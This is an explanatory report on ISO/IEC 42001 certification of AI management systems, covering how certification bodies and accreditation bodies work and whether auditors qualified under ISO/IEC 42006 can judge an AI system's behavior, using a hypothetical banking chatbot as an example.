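# Whether certification auditors can competently judge the behavior of AI systems

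## What is an AI management-system certificate, and who issues it?

An AI management-system certificate is an independent company's statement that an organization manages its AI as the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 requires. The certificate covers the organization's AI management system (AIMS), which is the set of policies, roles, processes and records it uses to govern the AI it develops, provides or uses. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard in December 2023 (ISO, 2023), and adoption is voluntary. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes it as the first international standard to set requirements for an AI management system. Organizations have long held similar certificates for quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001).

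Suppose a company sells banks a chatbot that answers account holders' questions and can block a lost card. A bank thinking of buying the chatbot asks whether the company holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

### From the standard to the certificate

ISO writes standards but does not certify organizations against them. ISO's *How to become a certification body* explains that certification is done by independent, largely private companies called certification bodies. A certification body audits the client against the standard and, if satisfied, issues a certificate under its own name and logo. The certification body is responsible for the certificate, though people sometimes mistake it for ISO's endorsement because it also carries the number of an ISO standard.

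The chatbot company hires a certification body. Accreditation is the usual way for the bank to know whether that body is any good. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, ANAB in the United States or NABCB in India, assesses whether certification bodies are competent and impartial. It assesses them against ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for anyone who certifies management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, a supplement for AI that ISO (2025) published in July 2025. According to UKAS's *Celebrating a new milestone in responsible AI assurance*, the British pilot programme for ISO/IEC 42001 has ended and applications remain open.

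Accreditation is optional, however. ISO recommends that certification bodies follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, but each one decides whether to have an accreditation body verify that it does. A company can therefore hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from a certification body that no accreditation body has checked, so the bank would have to find out whether the certification body is accredited.

Accreditation bodies in turn evaluate one another against a further standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and this peer evaluation supports an arrangement for recognizing each other's accreditations. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran the arrangement for management-system certification until the end of 2025. On 1 January 2026 a single organization took over from the IAF and its laboratory counterpart, ILAC, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation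 Organizations* (2026). The new organization is a not-for-profit society registered in New Zealand. It took the short name Global ACI in April 2026, according to *A New Global Identity for Accreditation* (2026), a notice from the Australian accreditation body NATA.

The principle is "accredited once, accepted everywhere" (UKAS, *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*). If the chatbot company holds a certificate from a body that UKAS has accredited, a bank in Singapore is meant to be able to accept it as readily as a bank in London. APAC, the regional group for Asia and the Pacific, included AI management systems among its fields by September 2025 (APAC, 2026). Buyers will still see the old IAF mark for a while, because it stays valid during the transition and Global ACI has paused the introduction of its own mark while it completes trademark registrations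 (NATA, *Key Updates on the Transition to the Global ACI MRA Mark*, 2026).

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires of an organization

Several standards bodies have adopted the text of ISO/IEC 42001. SIST (2026), the Slovenian standards institute, published its edition of the European version in May 2026, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) is identical to the international standard. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. ISO's management-system standards share this numbering, the clause titles and much of the wording, so an auditor from information security will find the structure familiar.

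| Clause | What the organization must do | What the chatbot company might do |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Determine its role toward its AI systems, the parties with a stake in them, and the boundary of the AIMS | Record that it is a provider, and draw the boundary around the chatbot business |
| 5. Leadership | Set an AI policy and assign responsibilities | Have its directors approve the policy and name a head of AI risk |
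| 6. Planning | Assess risks and impacts, choose controls, set objectives | Set a ceiling on the share of wrong answers |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and controlled documents | Keep evidence of its engineers' training |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans, repeat the assessments, control what outside suppliers provide | Reassess the risks before it changes the language model it rents |
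| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor and measure, conduct internal audits, have top management review the results | Sample the chat logs every month |
| 10. Improvement | Correct nonconformities (failures to meet a requirement) and deal with their causes | Find out why one release skipped its tests, and change the release procedure |

Clause 6 contains much of the standard's AI-specific material. For the risk assessment, the organization first sets its own criteria for separating acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then identifies the risks that could help or hinder its AI objectives, assesses the possible consequences for itself, individuals and societies, estimates the likelihood where it can, and ranks the results against its criteria. Repeated assessments must be able to produce consistent, valid and comparable results. The clause does not set the boundary between acceptable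 and unacceptable risk. Dhiman observes that the standard as a whole also leaves the definition of a high or unacceptable risk to context, contract or, in the European Union, the law.

In an impact assessment, the organization determines how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. For the chatbot, one foreseeable misuse is a thief trying to talk it into revealing somebody else's balance. The organization takes the results into account in its risk assessment. Dhiman describes an impact assessment as due where the potential impact is high. Clause 8.4 has no such threshold and requires the organization to carry out impact assessments at planned intervals or when it proposes significant changes. However, the guidance in Annex B allows the organization's own procedures to define when one is needed.

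The organization then chooses its controls, which are measures that keep a risk in check or alter it. Annex A of the Bureau of Indian Standards edition lists 38 controls in nine areas, including AI policy, data, the system's life cycle, suppliers and customers. The organization need not use them all and may add its own, so two companies can meet the same standard with quite different controls. It must, however, compare its choice with the list to check that it has omitted nothing necessary. It records which controls it applies or excludes, and why, in a statement of applicability (SoA). Its management then approves the plan for treating the risks and accepts whatever risk remains.

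In 25 of the 38 controls, the organization has to document a policy, process, plan or result. The control closest to what the chatbot does is A.6.2.4, on verification and validation, which requires the organization to define and document how it will test the system and by what criteria. The organization chooses the tests and sets the pass mark, although Annex B gives fuller guidance on using test data that represent the intended domain of use, setting acceptable error rates, and planning how to evaluate the whole system for risks to people. Annex B also recommends that the organization evaluate the system against the documented criteria and, if it falls short, reconsider the intended use or manage the deficiencies.

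### The three-year cycle

ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the order of the audits. The first edition, ISO (2015), is still in force, and its latest periodic review closed in March 2026. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a summary by an American accreditation body, outlines the steps.

In its application, the client states the scope it wants the certificate to cover and lists its sites, its processes, the work it outsources and any consultant who helped with the management system. The certification body reviews the application and considers whether it is competent to do the job. If it accepts, it works out how much audit time the client needs and appoints a team.

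The initial audit has two stages. Stage 1 mainly checks whether the client is ready for stage 2. The auditors review the client's documents, assess how well it understands the standard, and check whether it is planning and performing internal audits and management reviews. A weakness found in stage 1 can become a nonconformity later, so the certification body allows for the time the client needs to fix it when scheduling stage 2. In stage 2, the auditors visit the client's site to evaluate whether it has put the management system into practice and whether the system is effective. They gather a sample of evidence by interviewing people, watching processes and reading records. If the client fails a specific requirement, they record a nonconformity with the evidence for it. They must not suggest the cause or the remedy, which the client has to work out for itself.

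The auditors make a recommendation, but a competent person who took no part in the audit reviews the file and grants or refuses the certificate. Before that decision, the client must have resolved any major nonconformity and have a plan to correct any minor ones. If the certification body cannot verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of the last day of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2 before recommending certification.

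The certification decision starts a three-year cycle. The certification body conducts shorter surveillance audits at least once each calendar year, the first no more than 12 months after the decision. In the third year, before the certificate expires, it conducts a recertification audit, and a new cycle begins.

In the year between two audits, a company may replace the language model underlying its chatbot, perhaps more than once. Clause 8 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires the company to control such changes and to reassess the risks when the changes are significant. The next surveillance audit can check how the company handled the change, some months after it happened.

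### Certifying the company and certifying the chatbot

The audits described so far assess the company. According to the introduction to ISO/IEC 17021-1, reproduced in ÚNMS SR's Slovak edition, *STN EN ISO/IEC 17021-1* (2015), certification demonstrates that a management system conforms to the specified requirements, that it can consistently achieve its stated policy and objectives, and that the organization has implemented it effectively.

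A different standard, ISO/IEC 17065, applies to bodies that certify products, processes and services. According to ISO (2012), product certification aims to give confidence that the product itself "fulfils specified requirements", and software counts as a product. Some product schemes only test a specimen. Others also assess the supplier's quality management system and continue to test samples from production and the open market. Accreditation bodies also separate management-system certification from product certification. For example, NABCB (2026) lists ISO/IEC 42001 among its management-system schemes and has a separate list for product certification.

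Suppose the chatbot company seeks both certificates. For the first, an auditor checks whether the company foresaw that a thief might coax account details out of the chatbot, set a criterion for such cases, ran the tests and kept the results, and what it did about the failures. For the second, an evaluator starts from a list of requirements for the chatbot, such as never disclosing a balance to someone who has not logged in. The evaluator then checks the chatbot against that list, most naturally by asking it many questions. The company could earn only the first certificate if its own tests were diligent but too easy, or only the second if its chatbot behaved well but it had no records to explain why.

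The second route, product certification, depends on someone having written requirements for the product. ISO/IEC 17065 sets requirements for the certifier and leaves those for the product to the particular certification scheme, whose owner may be a government authority, a trade association or the certification body itself.

The same distinction applies to food production. IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Certification to ISO 22000* explains that a certificate for a food-safety management system does not certify the food, and that a certified producer may still have to recall products.

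Certifying a management system is not completely separate from certifying a product. ISO notes that certifiers can integrate ISO/IEC 42006, the supplement for AI auditors, into wider schemes for AI products under ISO/IEC 17065. More important here, an audit of the management system can also involve the chatbot's behavior, because ISO/IEC 42001 defines "performance" to include the results an organization achieves by using AI systems as well as the results of the AIMS. If the company's objective is that fewer than one answer in a thousand misstates a fee, an auditor who finds the AIMS capable of achieving it has to form some view on whether the company's tests could reveal a higher rate.

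Behavior here means what an AI system outputs or does, such as the chatbot's answers or the blocking of a card. It includes how the system responds to unusual or hostile inputs, such as a message in two languages or a pasted document that contains hidden instructions to the chatbot, so ordinary questions reveal only part of it. Dhiman includes robustness to shifting data and adversarial conditions among the things a company's AI governance must address. Behavior can also change after a test. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 gives the example of systems that keep learning during use, and a new model or a new instruction from the developer can have the same effect. A test result therefore applies to a particular version of the chatbot and to the inputs the testers tried.

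The auditors who visit the company qualify by showing that they can audit AI management systems. Can people with that qualification also judge how the chatbot behaves?

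## What must a certification auditor know about AI?

Clause 7 of ISO/IEC 42006, the supplement for AI auditors, lists the qualifications for auditing an AI management system. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist dated April 2026, reproduces the clause beside the general rules of ISO/IEC 17021-1. Certification bodies seeking NABCB accreditation fill it in to show where their procedures meet each requirement.

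Under the clause, the certification body writes its own competence criteria for the knowledge and skills that each job in the certification process requires, and evaluates each person against them before giving that person any responsibility. The clause does not prescribe an examination, but an auditor's initial evaluation must include a witnessed audit, in which a competent evaluator observes the auditor at work. ISO/IEC 42006 lists the AI-related subjects that the criteria must cover and sets minimum amounts of experience and training. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), a page from the British standards body, says the criteria are this specific because the certification market is new.

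### What each auditor must know, and what the team can share

Clause 7 separates the knowledge that each auditor needs from the knowledge that the audit team needs only collectively.

| Subject | Each auditor | The team collectively |
|---|---|---|
| AI | General concepts and terms, the life cycle of an AI system, how organizations govern and manage AI | Algorithms, data science and machine learning, with their methods and tools; software development |
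| The standard | ISO/IEC 42001 and the documents that make up an AIMS | All the controls in Annex A and how organizations implement them |
| Risk | Risks typical of the client's business sector | Risk management, impact assessment, data quality, bias and, where it applies, information security |
| Auditing | Principles of auditing, how management systems work, how to monitor and measure an AIMS | Tracing signs of an incident that seriously affected people back to the relevant part of the AIMS |
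| The client | Terms, processes and practices of the sector | Effects of the client's structure and outsourcing; good practice on trustworthy AI in the sector |
| Law | | Legal obligations that apply to AI |

Each auditor must also have the skill to apply knowledge of AI, although nobody has to cover every area. An auditor visiting the chatbot company has to know what a language model is and what happens to an AI system between its design and its retirement, but can leave it to a colleague to know how the model learned or how a set of test questions can be biased. An auditor working alone needs everything in both columns, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the audit team to have all the competence that the certification body has identified for the audit.

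The criteria also have to fit the client, so the certification body sets them for each "technical area". This can be a field of AI such as computer vision, an application such as fraud detection, or a combination of the two. For the chatbot company, the area might be natural language processing in retail banking. A team competent to audit a maker of driverless cars would not automatically qualify to audit the chatbot company.

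### How deep the knowledge must go

A table in the standard marks with an "X" each subject that a given job requires. In the final draft, ISO (2025), the "X" means that the certification body itself defines "the criteria and depth of knowledge and skills", and the published text that NABCB reproduces has the same sentence. The standard therefore requires somebody on the team to know about bias, but the certification body decides how much they must know. BSI describes the standard as detailing the level of expertise for each role. The standard does this for minimum experience, but hardly for the subjects in the table.

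The depth of an auditor's knowledge can change the outcome of an audit. Suppose the chatbot company checks its objective of fewer than one misstated fee per thousand answers with 500 randomly chosen questions, and finds no errors. An auditor with a shallow knowledge of testing finds a documented criterion, a documented test and a pass. An auditor who knows some statistics works out that a chatbot with twice the permitted error rate would still answer all 500 questions correctly about 37% of the time (0.998 to the power of 500), so the test is too small to show that the company has met its objective. Both auditors could meet the competence criteria of certification bodies that follow ISO/IEC 42006, if they worked for different bodies that required different depths of knowledge.

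There are good reasons for leaving the choice open. A shop that uses an off-the-shelf translation tool and a company that trains models to read X-rays can both seek the certificate, and a single required level of expertise would be too high for the first or too low for the second. The certification body must also show that its methods of evaluating people work, so it cannot just declare its auditors competent. The owner of a certification scheme built on ISO/IEC 42001 can add competence requirements, which the certification body must then apply under ISO/IEC 42006. IAF (2025), which reports lessons from an accreditation pilot, describes ISO/IEC 42001 as intentionally general and recommends pairing it, in higher-risk contexts, with sector schemes that add testable criteria. Without such a scheme, the certification body and whoever checks it determine how much expertise auditors need.

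### Requirements for the people behind the audit

The result also depends on the knowledge of people other than the auditors. Clause 7 also sets requirements for those who review the client's application and choose the team, those who review the audit report and those who decide on the certificate.

The staff who review the report face the most demanding requirements. They must know nearly all the subjects in both columns of the table, including machine learning, data quality and bias, and meet the same minimum experience requirement as auditors.

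The person who makes the final decision can have less specialized knowledge, as long as a different employee reviews the report. A note in the standard exempts the decision-maker from the criteria on work experience, training, audit practice and keeping up to date. If one employee does both jobs, the reviewer's criteria apply. ISO/IEC 17021-1 still requires the decision-maker to understand the standard and to be competent to evaluate the results of an audit. But because of the exemption, the reviewer may be the last person in the process who could recognize that the 500-question test is too small.

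The requirements are lightest for the person who reviews the application. This employee must know the standard, the law on AI, general AI concepts, and the terms and risks of the client's sector, but need not know about machine learning, bias, data quality or risk assessment methods. The certification body must have access to technical expertise for advice, but this employee has to recognize when a client's system requires a specialist.

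### Minimum experience, applied to two résumés

Clause 7.2.2.2 sets the criteria for selecting auditors. Each auditor must have:

- professional education or training equivalent to a university education;
- four or more years of full-time work in data protection or information technology, and a year or more of experience related to AI;
- at least 24 hours of training that covers AIMS audits and audit management;
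- at least ten audit days, or at least three management-system audits with both stages, within the last five years;
- up-to-date knowledge of AI systems and auditing, maintained through professional development and audits.

The clause is unclear about whether the AI year can fall within the four years or must be added to them. The audits can be of any management system, such as one for quality. A more experienced auditor supervises the future auditor during these audits, which must include at least one initial certification or recertification audit and at least one surveillance audit. All the required training hours concern auditing, and there is no minimum for instruction in AI.

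Two hypothetical applicants want to audit the chatbot company. The first, Judith, has a degree in business informatics and nine years in information technology, the last five auditing information security. She has done more than 20 audits against ISO/IEC 27001. For one year she managed access rights and privacy records for a team building a fraud detector, but she never tested the detector. She now takes a three-day course on auditing AI management systems.

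Judith meets every numerical criterion. The year of experience must be "related to AI systems", and since the clause doesn't specify a role, her certification body can accept the year she spent near the fraud detector. The body must still confirm that she knows the general concepts of AI, to whatever depth it has chosen, and observe her conducting an audit.

Martin has a doctorate in machine learning and has spent six years evaluating language models. He builds sets of test questions, tries to trick chatbots into disclosing private data and estimates how often they fail. His education qualifies, and so does his work if the certification body counts model evaluation as information technology. The three-day course would meet the training requirement. But he has never audited a management system, and he cannot serve as an auditor until he has completed the required supervised audits.

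The criteria have some justification, because much of an audit consists of interviewing people, sampling records and matching evidence to a specific requirement, and Martin may be bad at all of it. Judith would probably notice that nobody approved the last release or that the risk assessment omits the supplier of the language model. Ten days is also not a very high barrier if a certification body is willing to take Martin on as a trainee.

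The two applicants must, however, prove different things. Martin must practice auditing in front of someone who already knows how to audit. Judith can make up for her lack of technical experience by spending a year around an AI project, and then only has to convince her own certification body that she has learned enough.

No criterion in clause 7 requires anyone to be able to design or run a test of an AI model. The closest requirements apply to the team collectively, which must know the methods and tools of machine learning, the controls in Annex A, including the one on verification and validation, and how organizations implement those controls. A conscientious certification body could interpret these as requiring somebody who can find the flaw in a test plan, while a less conscientious one could accept somebody who knows only that there should be a test plan. The requirement to know about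 "monitoring, measurement, analysis and evaluation" does not resolve this ambiguity, because it refers to the AIMS and not to the model.

The omission is understandable in a standard for people who assess a company's management, since they can read reports of the company's tests without running any themselves. But they also have to judge those tests, and criticizing a test requires much of the knowledge needed to design it, as the 500 questions illustrate.

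### Can a technical expert fill the gap?

ISO/IEC 42006 allows a group to supply the competence that the comparison of Judith and Martin requires of one person. A note in the standard says that certification draws on diverse competencies that may not be present "in one natural person", and that the certification body typically appoints a group of people who meet the criteria together. The obvious solution is to send both Judith and Martin to the chatbot company.

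Martin could go as a technical expert, a specialist who advises the audit team but may not act as an auditor. He would not have to meet the criteria on audit experience. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, an auditor would have to direct and accompany him. The certification body and the client would agree on his role during the audit. He could also help prepare and plan the audit.

This arrangement could work well. Before the visit, Martin reads the company's test reports and suggests that Judith ask how the engineers chose their 500 questions. On site, he learns that none of the questions mixed two languages, although many of the bank's customers do. He explains to Judith why this matters. She then checks the company's own test procedure, finds that it requires test data to represent the customers, and records a nonconformity, which Martin cannot do himself. The quality of the finding depends on both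 his expertise and her ability to understand him, which is a good argument for requiring every auditor to know at least the basics of AI.

A certification body need only appoint technical experts "as necessary". If the employee who reviewed the application did not see the need, Judith may arrive without Martin. The certification body has a second chance to notice after stage 1, when it must confirm that the team for stage 2 has the necessary competence. But the auditor who led stage 1 may be the one who confirms this. That could be Judith, who would have to recognize the limits of her own knowledge.

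The expert's own qualifications are also largely unspecified. According to a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1, the criteria for selecting technical experts depend on the needs of the team and the scope of the audit, and NABCB's checklist contains no minimum specific to AI. A certification body could choose Martin or a software developer who has used a language model but never evaluated one.

ISO/IEC 42006 also prohibits outsourcing within ISO/IEC 42001 certification, so the certification body cannot hire a company that specializes in testing models to do part of the audit. It can hire an employee of such a company under an individual contract, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not count this as outsourcing. That person must agree in writing to rules on confidentiality and impartiality and disclose any ties to the client. The prohibition keeps responsibility for the audit with the certification body, but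 the body gets one evaluator's judgment without the help of the testing company's other staff.

### Who trains the first team leaders?

To lead an audit team, an auditor must have taken an active part in all stages of at least three management-system audits, from the initial scoping to the formal report. An experienced AI management system (AIMS) auditor who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits must have supervised this work. When a standard is new, few people have conducted three audits under it, so few can supervise prospective lead auditors.

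For up to two years after its year of publication, ISO/IEC 42006 allows participation in three ISO/IEC 27001 audits to replace participation in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. ISO published the standard in 2025, so this period appears to last until the end of 2027.

The wording is ambiguous, but the substitution most naturally applies to the supervisor, since the team leader's own three audits can be of any management system. If so, a new team leader can qualify under a supervisor whose three audits were all of information security, even if neither of them has ever completed an audit of an AI management system.

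An exception like this was probably unavoidable, and information security is a sensible field to borrow from. ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 both require a risk assessment, a choice of controls and a statement of applicability, so an auditor who has tested the connections between these in one standard can do so in the other. However, ISO/IEC 27001 audits do not provide practice in judging whether an organization has measured its AI system's errors properly.

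The effects may also outlast the transition. Auditors who qualify as leaders before 2028 will accumulate their three ISO/IEC 42001 audits and supervise those who follow. These audits count equally no matter how complex the AI systems are, so an auditor could qualify as a supervisor by auditing three companies that use purchased writing assistants and none that train their own models. If the early leaders concentrate on policies and approvals because that is what they know, their trainees will probably learn to do the same.

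### How information-security auditors qualify

Information security certification is much older, and its rules for auditors have recently moved in the opposite direction. The Hong Kong Accreditation Service (HKAS) has turned two editions of these rules into checklists, both titled *Management System Checklist (for ISMS certification)*. The 2024 checklist covers ISO/IEC 27006:2015, and the 2025 checklist covers its successor, ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024.

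| | Information security, 2015 | Information security, 2024 | AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work experience | Four years in information technology, at least two of them in information security | "Sufficient" experience in both | Four years in information technology or data protection, and one year related to AI |
| Training | Five days | "Sufficient" | 24 hours |
| Audit practice | Ten days on site, all on information-security systems | The same | Ten days or three audits, on any management system |
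| Team leader's own audits | Three, all of information security | The same | Three, of any management system |
| Technical experts | University-level education, the same work experience as auditors, current experience | University-level education, sufficient experience, current knowledge | No AI-specific minimum in NABCB's checklist |

The AI standard resembles the older edition but requires less time in the specialist field. The 2024 edition removed the fixed numbers of years and days. IAF (2024) listed this among the main differences and gave certification bodies until 31 March 2026 to switch.

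The new freedom soon led someone to ask European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, whether six months or a year of experience would be enough if a certification body lowered its requirement from four years. European Accreditation replied in *Question 49.1 ISO/IEC 27006-1 vs ISO/IEC 27006* (2025) that there is no set limit. The certification body decides how much experience is enough, and must be able to demonstrate that its auditors have the required knowledge and skills.

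Years of employment are a poor measure of competence, and a fixed minimum can exclude a brilliant newcomer while admitting someone who learned little in a decade. But judging competence directly requires assessors who are competent themselves. A certification body that has audited information security for many years has experienced staff who can tell whether a candidate is good enough. In a new field it may have none, so a crude minimum offers some protection against a very low standard. This fits BSI's explanation that the AI criteria are specific because the market is new.

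The difference in required audit practice is more revealing. Even after dropping the fixed years, the information-security standard still requires ten days of auditing information-security systems. The AI standard accepts ten days of auditing quality management instead. When ISO published the AI standard, too few AI audits had taken place for every trainee to learn on, but unlike the substitution for team leaders, this allowance has no end date.

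### What a personal credential adds

Auditors can also obtain individual credentials. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certification body to show that each auditor acquired knowledge and skills through "recognized AIMS-specific qualifications". The body must also show professional development records and, where applicable, training courses, auditor registration and AIMS audits witnessed by another competent auditor.

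One such credential is ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor, from PECB, a Canadian company that trains and certifies professionals. The July 2026 version of PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Scheme* requires candidates to pass an exam and to have 300 hours of audit activities and five years of professional experience, including two in AI management. The scheme requires twice as much AI experience as ISO/IEC 42006 and, at eight hours a day, nearly four times as many audit days. But experience in AI management does not have to involve testing a model.

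PECB's documents differ on what counts toward the 300 hours. The description of its digital badge, *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor*, refers to experience auditing AI management systems, whereas the scheme's table refers to management-system audits in general. According to PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor Candidate Handbook* (2024), internal audits and pre-audits count as well as certification audits.

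The exam has 80 multiple-choice questions, each with three possible answers. Candidates may consult the standard, their course materials and notes. Twelve questions cover the principles of AI and AI management systems, eight cover the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001, and the other 60 concern auditing. The pass mark is 70% of the whole exam, or 56 questions, so a candidate could get every question on AI principles wrong and still pass.

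The syllabus includes some technical content. Candidates should be able to explain machine learning and neural networks, and to draw up "audit test plans", which set out how an auditor will check a client's controls. The syllabus also lists technical verification among the ways to collect evidence. But the sample questions in the PECB handbook, about an audit of an AI company, would need only minor changes to fit a company in an unrelated industry. They cover where the audit should take place, how to classify documents that lack version numbers and approval dates, and whether the auditors should have put their conclusions in writing.

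The accreditation bodies IAS, UKAS and COFRAC (France) have also accredited PECB under ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for organizations that certify people. The PECB scheme still cites the 2012 edition, which is permissible for now because such organizations have until March 2029 to adopt the March 2026 revision (IAS, 2026). This accreditation covers how PECB examines and certifies people. It does not authorize a credential holder to audit for a certification body, which must still evaluate and authorize the person itself.

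The grade of the credential also matters. The 2024 handbook offers a Provisional Auditor credential that requires passing the same exam and having at least a secondary education, but no work or audit experience. Martin could have that credential within weeks, but he would still need his ten supervised audit days.

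## Who checks the certification bodies, and what do they check?

ISO/IEC 42006 leaves each certification body to decide how much its auditors must know about AI. To be accredited, the body must justify that decision to assessors from a national accreditation body and show that it follows the decision in practice. The assessors read its documents, visit its office and watch its auditors at work.

### From application to accreditation

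Suppose Judith's employer applies to ANAB, the American accreditation body. ANAB's *Management Systems Accreditation Manual* (2021) describes the procedure. The employer first sends evidence that it meets the main requirements of ISO/IEC 17021-1, and then applies for ISO/IEC 42001. ANAB's staff check that they have competent assessors and experts available for that standard. They also announce the application on ANAB's website, and anyone can comment on it for 30 days.

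An assessor then reviews the documents. On NABCB's checklist, for example, the assessor marks "yes" or "no" beside each procedure that the applicant has cited, and adds comments. This works well for a definite requirement, such as having a contract with every client, but less well for knowledge of AI, because an applicant can answer the clause with a shallow definition of what its people must know. An assessor could object that ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the knowledge "necessary to effectively perform" the audit, but would need an opinion on how much knowledge that is.

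Before the office assessment, the applicant must have audited itself and taken at least one client from application to a certification decision and a draft certificate. At the office, ANAB's assessors check whether the applicant works as its documents describe. They can, for example, compare the competence criteria with Judith's personnel record and see how her employer decided that she met them.

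Finally, ANAB watches the applicant's auditors carry out both stages of an initial audit, preferably at the same client. It sends as many assessors as there are auditors, not counting technical experts. The applicant must resolve any nonconformities before a subcommittee of ANAB's accreditation committee decides whether to accredit it.

Accreditation lasts up to five years, during which ANAB normally assesses the certification body's office every year. It also witnesses audits at least once a year for each standard, unless its rule for that standard sets a different frequency. The rule for AI management systems is Accreditation Rule 59, which ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* page lists among the requirements.

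### How many audits, and of what kind?

NABCB's *Accreditation Criteria for Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (2026) does not specify how many of a certifier's audits the accreditation body must witness, and UKAS has not announced a number for AI. IAF's *Witnessing Activities for the Accreditation of Management Systems Certification Bodies* (2019) sets the international minimum, but IAF wrote its numerical rules for certifiers of quality, environmental and workplace-safety management. Before accrediting such a certifier, the accreditation body normally witnesses both stages of an audit for at least one client.

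For quality management, IAF also divided the economy into 14 clusters, such as food, construction and aerospace. In the first five years after accreditation, the accreditation body must witness at least one audit in each cluster that the certifier covers. IAF made no such division for AI. NABCB decided not to specify sectors either. It requires each certifier to define its own, based on the client's line of business, the risk of the AI and the complexity of the processing.

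An accreditation body could therefore watch Judith's employer audit a shop that uses a translation tool, and the employer could later audit a company that trains models to read X-rays. IAF's general rules require a sample that represents the whole scope of the accreditation, so a careful accreditation body would want to see both kinds of audit. But AI has no equivalent of the fixed list that quality certifiers must satisfy, so its coverage depends on the accreditation body's judgment.

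This seems unlikely to change soon. Global ACI, IAF's successor, kept IAF's mandatory documents in force for peer evaluations until it has its own (*Approved Resolutions Second General Assembly*, 2025). It also took over nine unfinished IAF documents, including a revision of the witnessing rules, but none of the nine is about AI.

### What an assessor can do during a witnessed audit

Before the visit, the assessor receives the audit plan, evidence of the team's competence and the reasons for the amount of audit time. Under IAF's rules, the assessor must observe the audit without questioning the client or giving the auditors an opinion, but can ask for any client document that the auditors have reviewed. Afterwards, the assessor reports on the team's competence, how it sampled and followed up evidence, and any significant findings it missed.

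Suppose an assessor accompanies Judith to the chatbot company and watches her accept the test of 500 questions. An assessor who knows some statistics can ask for the same test report, see that the test is too small, and record that Judith missed a significant finding. Her employer would then have to look for the cause, and might discover that its competence criteria don't require anyone to understand sample sizes. Correcting the criteria could improve all its later audits.

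An assessor without that knowledge would see nothing wrong with the audit. If Judith never asked for the test report, the assessor might not see it either, because the right of access covers only what the auditors reviewed. The assessor could still notice that she had skipped the control on verification and validation.

### What do the assessors know about AI?

ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, requires each body to describe the competence needed for every activity in the accreditation process. IAF's witnessing rules add that the assessment team must be competent in the relevant field. Neither requirement specifies what an assessor should know about AI.

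Information security has more specific rules. IAF's *Knowledge Requirements for Accreditation Body Personnel for Information Security Management Systems* (2020) lists the knowledge required for each part of the assessor's work. Each assessor must know the terminology, the relevant standards and the general legal requirements. The team must also understand security technology and, when it witnesses an audit, the client's processes and the threats typical of the client's technical area. Accreditation bodies still decide how deep the knowledge must go, but they cannot omit a subject. IAF reissued the document in 2023 but appears never to have published an equivalent for AI.

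In 2024, UKAS was developing competence criteria for its own AI assessment teams while preparing its pilot, according to its *Pilot accreditation update*. None of UKAS, ANAB and NABCB appears to have published such criteria. Outsiders cannot tell whether an assessor must be able to criticize a test of an AI model, though the criteria may be demanding.

UKAS seems to have recognized the need for specialists. By September 2025, it had formed a technical advisory committee and hired specialists under contract, and it was inviting more technical experts to contribute. An accreditation body can put an expert on its assessment team, just as a certification body can send Martin along with Judith. If someone like Martin accompanied the assessor, at least one of them would probably object to the 500-question test.

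The published training mostly concerns standards and procedures. UKAS hosts the AIQI Consortium's free, self-paced *ISO/IEC 42006 Course*, which accreditation bodies from the Netherlands, Australia, Israel and Canada helped to develop or review. The course covers the standard's requirements on competence, impartiality, audit time and the certification process, and is open to assessors, auditors and their clients. It could teach an assessor that the audit team must know about bias, but it is not a course in measuring bias.

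*UKAS Competence process* (Shaw, 2016) described general training at UKAS that began with four to six weeks of induction, including a week-long course for lead assessors. New staff also took a two-day course on each accreditation standard, with exercises and case studies. This is serious preparation for checking a certification body, but it would not by itself teach anyone to evaluate a language model.

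Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another, which could in principle expose a lack of expertise. But according to IAF's *Annex 1* (2025), the worldwide recognition arrangement at the end of 2024 listed ISO/IEC 27001 as a separate field but not ISO/IEC 42001, so AI certification came only under the general heading of management systems. APAC's inclusion of AI certification in 2025 was a step toward more specific evaluation, but the evaluators will also need someone who can recognize a weak AI audit.

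### What did the accreditation pilots find?

Accreditation bodies began work on AI before ISO had finished ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that audit AI management systems. ANAB launched its programme in January 2024, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management Systems*, about 18 months before ISO published the standard. Others used pilots to work out what to require.

*Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, by Sartoretto, published on IAF's news site in September 2025, gives the most informative account. It describes a pilot that the Standards Council of Canada (SCC), the national accreditation body, started before ISO/IEC 42001 was final. In one part, SCC tried out an assessment of an organization's AI management system against the draft standard. In the other, it reviewed AI products and services under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product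 certifiers. SCC wanted to find out how an organization's controls relate to evidence about its products.

The pilot led SCC to tighten its expectations for evidence, clarify what auditors must be competent to do, and update its training for assessors. It also showed that organizations need to keep an inventory of their AI systems, trace where their data come from, control changes, and manage the risks of models they rent. An auditor of the chatbot company would want to know which version of the rented language model is in use and what happens when the supplier replaces it.

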